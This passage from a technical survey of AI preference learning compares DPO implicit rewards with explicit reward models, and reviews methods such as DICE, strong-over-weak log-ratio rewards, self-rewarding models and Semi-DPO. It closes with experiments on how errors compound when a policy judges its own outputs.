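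| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| RewardMATH | Maths solutions from another test set | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

As the theory predicts, the explicit reward was better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The theory does not explain why the implicit reward did better when models trained on chat data judged maths and code. That advantage may not be reliable, since in Lin and colleagues' tests Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% on reasoning pairs with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one.

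The two studies also disagree about familiar data. Razin and colleagues found an accuracy gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback's own test pairs, while Lin and colleagues found less than 3. Lin and colleagues tuned DPO's training settings for accuracy, which may have narrowed their gap. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on wording could also help explain why PPO with a separate reward model tends to do slightly better than DPO on the same pairs.

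### Bootstrapping from implicit rewards

A policy's own responses are a special case, because the implicit reward only has to rank text that the policy is likely to write. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this idea. It starts from a policy that has already gone through DPO and repeats these steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
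2. Score them by implicit reward, with a penalty for each character.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and set the penalty so that chosen and rejected responses have about the same average length.
4. Mix the new pairs with some of the original preference pairs.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as the new reference model.

Chen and colleagues applied DICE to two models that had learned from UltraFeedback. They compared it with further DPO on the old pairs, and with asking the policy to grade its responses in words. The length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 were:

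| Method | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Zephyr-7B, round 2 | Llama-3-8B, round 1 | Llama-3-8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.7 | – | 18.2 | – |
| More DPO on the old pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Policy grades responses in words | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

DICE improved both models by 8 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers had also used that benchmark to choose training settings for every method, so the absolute scores may be somewhat high. But DICE also beat the alternatives on Arena-Hard, which used a different judge model, raising Llama-3-8B from 22.3% to 39.1%.

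Much of the improvement depended on the length penalty. Without it, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. When Zephyr-7B trained on those pairs alone, its win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With the penalty, it reached 18.9%. Doubling the penalty shortened the average response from 2,109 characters to 876 and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

The original UltraFeedback pairs were almost balanced in length, so the policy did not simply copy a strong length bias from its labels. Much of the bias probably came from adding up small gains over many tokens, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses would have enlarged it.

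Chen and colleagues also report that the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's responses. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on about nine times as many pairs agreed on 65.6%. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, but the test favours the implicit reward. The pairs came from DICE's training data, and the implicit reward, with its length penalty, had already selected each pair as the best and worst of 16 responses. Its labels should be unusually reliable on such pairs, for the same reason that best-against-worst selection helped reward models. A fairer test would use random pairs of the policy's responses.

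DICE needs no new labels, but it still relies on the GPT-4 labels used for the initial DPO. It uses those labels again when it mixes the original pairs with the new ones. A half-and-half mixture worked best for Zephyr-7B, although in the first round it beat new pairs alone by only 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

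The implicit reward compares a policy with the model it started from. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, allow any two models from the same family:

r(x, y) = log(π_strong(y|x)/π_weak(y|x))

A response scores well if the stronger model assigns it a much higher probability than the weaker model does. Like the rule that labels responses by model size, this method uses a difference in ability between two models, but it can score responses from any source, including two from the same model.

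Xu and colleagues tried 221 pairs of models based on Llama and Mistral. They used Arena-Hard scores to measure each model's strength, and tested the accuracy of the resulting reward on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with human-checked labels. Accuracy generally rose with the difference in strength between the two models. When they were about equally strong, the reward was little better than guessing.

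For policies trained in several rounds of DPO, comparing a policy with its immediate predecessor worked less well than comparing it with the original base model. This may be because the log ratio of the third-round policy to the base model is the sum of the log ratios for each stage of training in between, while the ratio to the predecessor captures only what changed in the last round.

However, a larger gap in strength between the two models sometimes lowered accuracy. With one DPO-trained Mistral model as the strong model, RewardBench accuracy was 77.2% when the weak model was an SFT model and 71.9% when it was the weaker base model. Xu and colleagues raised the 77.2% to 82.6% by adding instructions about what to value, such as avoiding harm, before computing the two probabilities. Another language model sorted the prompts by topic so that each got suitable instructions. The best explicit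 reward model based on Mistral-7B scored 80.4%, and ArmoRM scored 90.4%.

They then labelled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, paired the best with the worst, and trained the same model on these pairs with SimPO.

| Labeller | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1,899 |
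| SFT model over base model | 23.3 | 23.5 | 1,720 |
| DPO model over SFT model | 39.9 | 34.6 | 2,008 |
| … with instructions by topic | 40.7 | 37.4 | 2,229 |
| … with safety instructions for every prompt | 30.0 | 39.4 | 2,850 |
| ArmoRM | 55.2 | 30.6 | 1,651 |

Training on ArmoRM's labels gave a score 14.5 points higher than training on the best log-ratio labels on AlpacaEval 2, but a lower score on Arena-Hard. Answer length probably accounts for some of the difference. The policy with the longest answers had the highest Arena-Hard score, but on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, it scored lower than the other policies that learned from the DPO model's ratio.

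The method requires few extra resources because the two models already exist, but it still depends on preference labels. When neither model had learned from preferences, as with the SFT and base models, the plain log ratio improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 0.4 points. The larger gains required a strong model already trained on preference data.

### Policies that judge their own responses in words

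A policy can also act as its own AI judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each one three times from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the grades and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, unless their scores were equal. DPO on these pairs produced the next version of the model, which then wrote and graded a new set of responses.

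The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after SFT, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. Yuan and colleagues checked the grades against human rankings and report that the model became better at grading responses as well as writing them. It did not improve at maths or logical reasoning, which they take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in maths by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

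The loop relied more on human data and other models than its name suggests. Before it began, the model was trained on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grades, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. A separate chat model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2's comparisons of successive versions determined when to stop training.

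Smaller models can judge responses poorly when asked for a verdict in words, even when their probabilities contain a useful signal. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the DPO-trained Mistral model scored 50.0% on RewardBench as a judge, no better than guessing, but scoring responses by the log ratio of its probabilities to the SFT model's gave 77.2%. Chen and colleagues suspect that a scale from 0 to 5 is also too coarse to distinguish between responses that are all fairly good.

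### Trusting agreed labels and relabelling the rest

The policy can also correct an existing dataset. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Semi-DPO, which trains image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL) rather than language models. They argue that a single human choice between two images hides conflicts, such as when one image matches the prompt better but the other has finer detail.

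Semi-DPO first scores each of 851,293 human-labelled pairs with five reward models. It keeps the human label only if all five models rank the pair the same way as the label, which happened for 176,999 pairs, or 21%. It trains the image generator on those pairs, then uses the generator's implicit reward to relabel the others. It then trains the generator again on the pairs where the implicit reward favours one image strongly enough. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise in many steps, and the implicit reward is more accurate at some steps than at others, so Semi-DPO varies the confidence threshold by step.

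Relabelling raised the average ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.80 in the first round and 0.82 in the second. ImageReward was one of the five reward models, but *Learning from Noisy Preferences* also reports an increase from 13.04 to 13.51 on MPS, which was not. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, Semi-DPO scored 47.3 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 43.0 for ordinary DPO adapted to diffusion models. With SDXL the scores were nearly equal, at 58.4 and 58.0.

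The method needs no explicit reward models during training, as the abstract states, but it uses five beforehand to decide which labels to trust. Using more of them gave better results. The ImageReward score after the initial training was 0.42 with two and 0.56 with all five. That score partly measures agreement with ImageReward, which was one of the models added.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method learns from a small set of labelled pairs and assigns labels to a large set of unpaired responses. Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with this method on 1% of UltraFeedback did better than strong alternatives that used 10%.

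### Whether the policy repeats its labeller's mistakes

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they are circular. If a policy has learned from wrong labels, its own labels will contain the same mistakes, and training on those labels will reinforce the mistakes.

With enough data, random errors in a minority of labels don't change how the policy ranks the responses, so relabelling the pairs by that ranking would remove the errors. This works only if the policy learns from similar pairs instead of memorising each label.

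Relabelling with the trained policy makes systematic errors worse. In the earlier example, the AI judge that favoured long answers mislabelled 20 of the 30 pairs in which the worse answer was longer. If a policy trained on those labels relabelled all 100 pairs, it would get all 30 wrong, and the error rate would rise from 20% to 30%. A confidence threshold would not help if the policy were confident in its biased labels.

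Repeated training can also reinforce the policy's existing tendencies. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a response's reward is its log probability under the current policy. If the next policy's log ratios match those rewards exactly, each response's new probability is proportional to the square of the old one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This helps if the most probable response is the best one, but if that response is wrong, training makes the error more likely.

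*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on the objection. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers to safety prompts, and 84.8% of its judgements initially matched those of GPT-5, which served as the standard. The researchers then flipped some of the matching judgements and trained for three rounds.

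With no flips, answer quality as rated by GPT-5 rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Correcting some of the model's errors instead raised it to 95.6%. Flips that lowered the initial agreement to 80.6% almost eliminated the gain, and at 72.1% agreement quality fell by 13.3 points. Ordinary DPO still improved Gao and colleagues' policy with 45% of labels wrong, so errors seem to do much more harm in the loop. The comparison is rough, though, because Llama-3.1-8B started close to the maximum, and its quality had more room to fall than to rise.

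Zhu and colleagues then measured the harm from wrong labels separately from the harm from the loop. They repeated the training with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. Both versions shared the first update. When initial agreement was 72.1%, answer quality then fell another 12.8 points if the judge changed with the policy, but only 0.1 points if the judge was frozen. When initial agreement was 17.0%, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Nearly all of the damage at moderate error rates therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the policy.

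This experiment used judgements in words, so it is only indirect evidence about implicit rewards. DICE has a similar loop, in which each round's policy supplies the next round's rewards, but its original preference pairs and length penalty stay outside the loop. Freezing the judge is a simple precaution, though a frozen judge may become less accurate as the policy's responses change. D2PO also updates its reward model during training, but with new labels from a trusted source.
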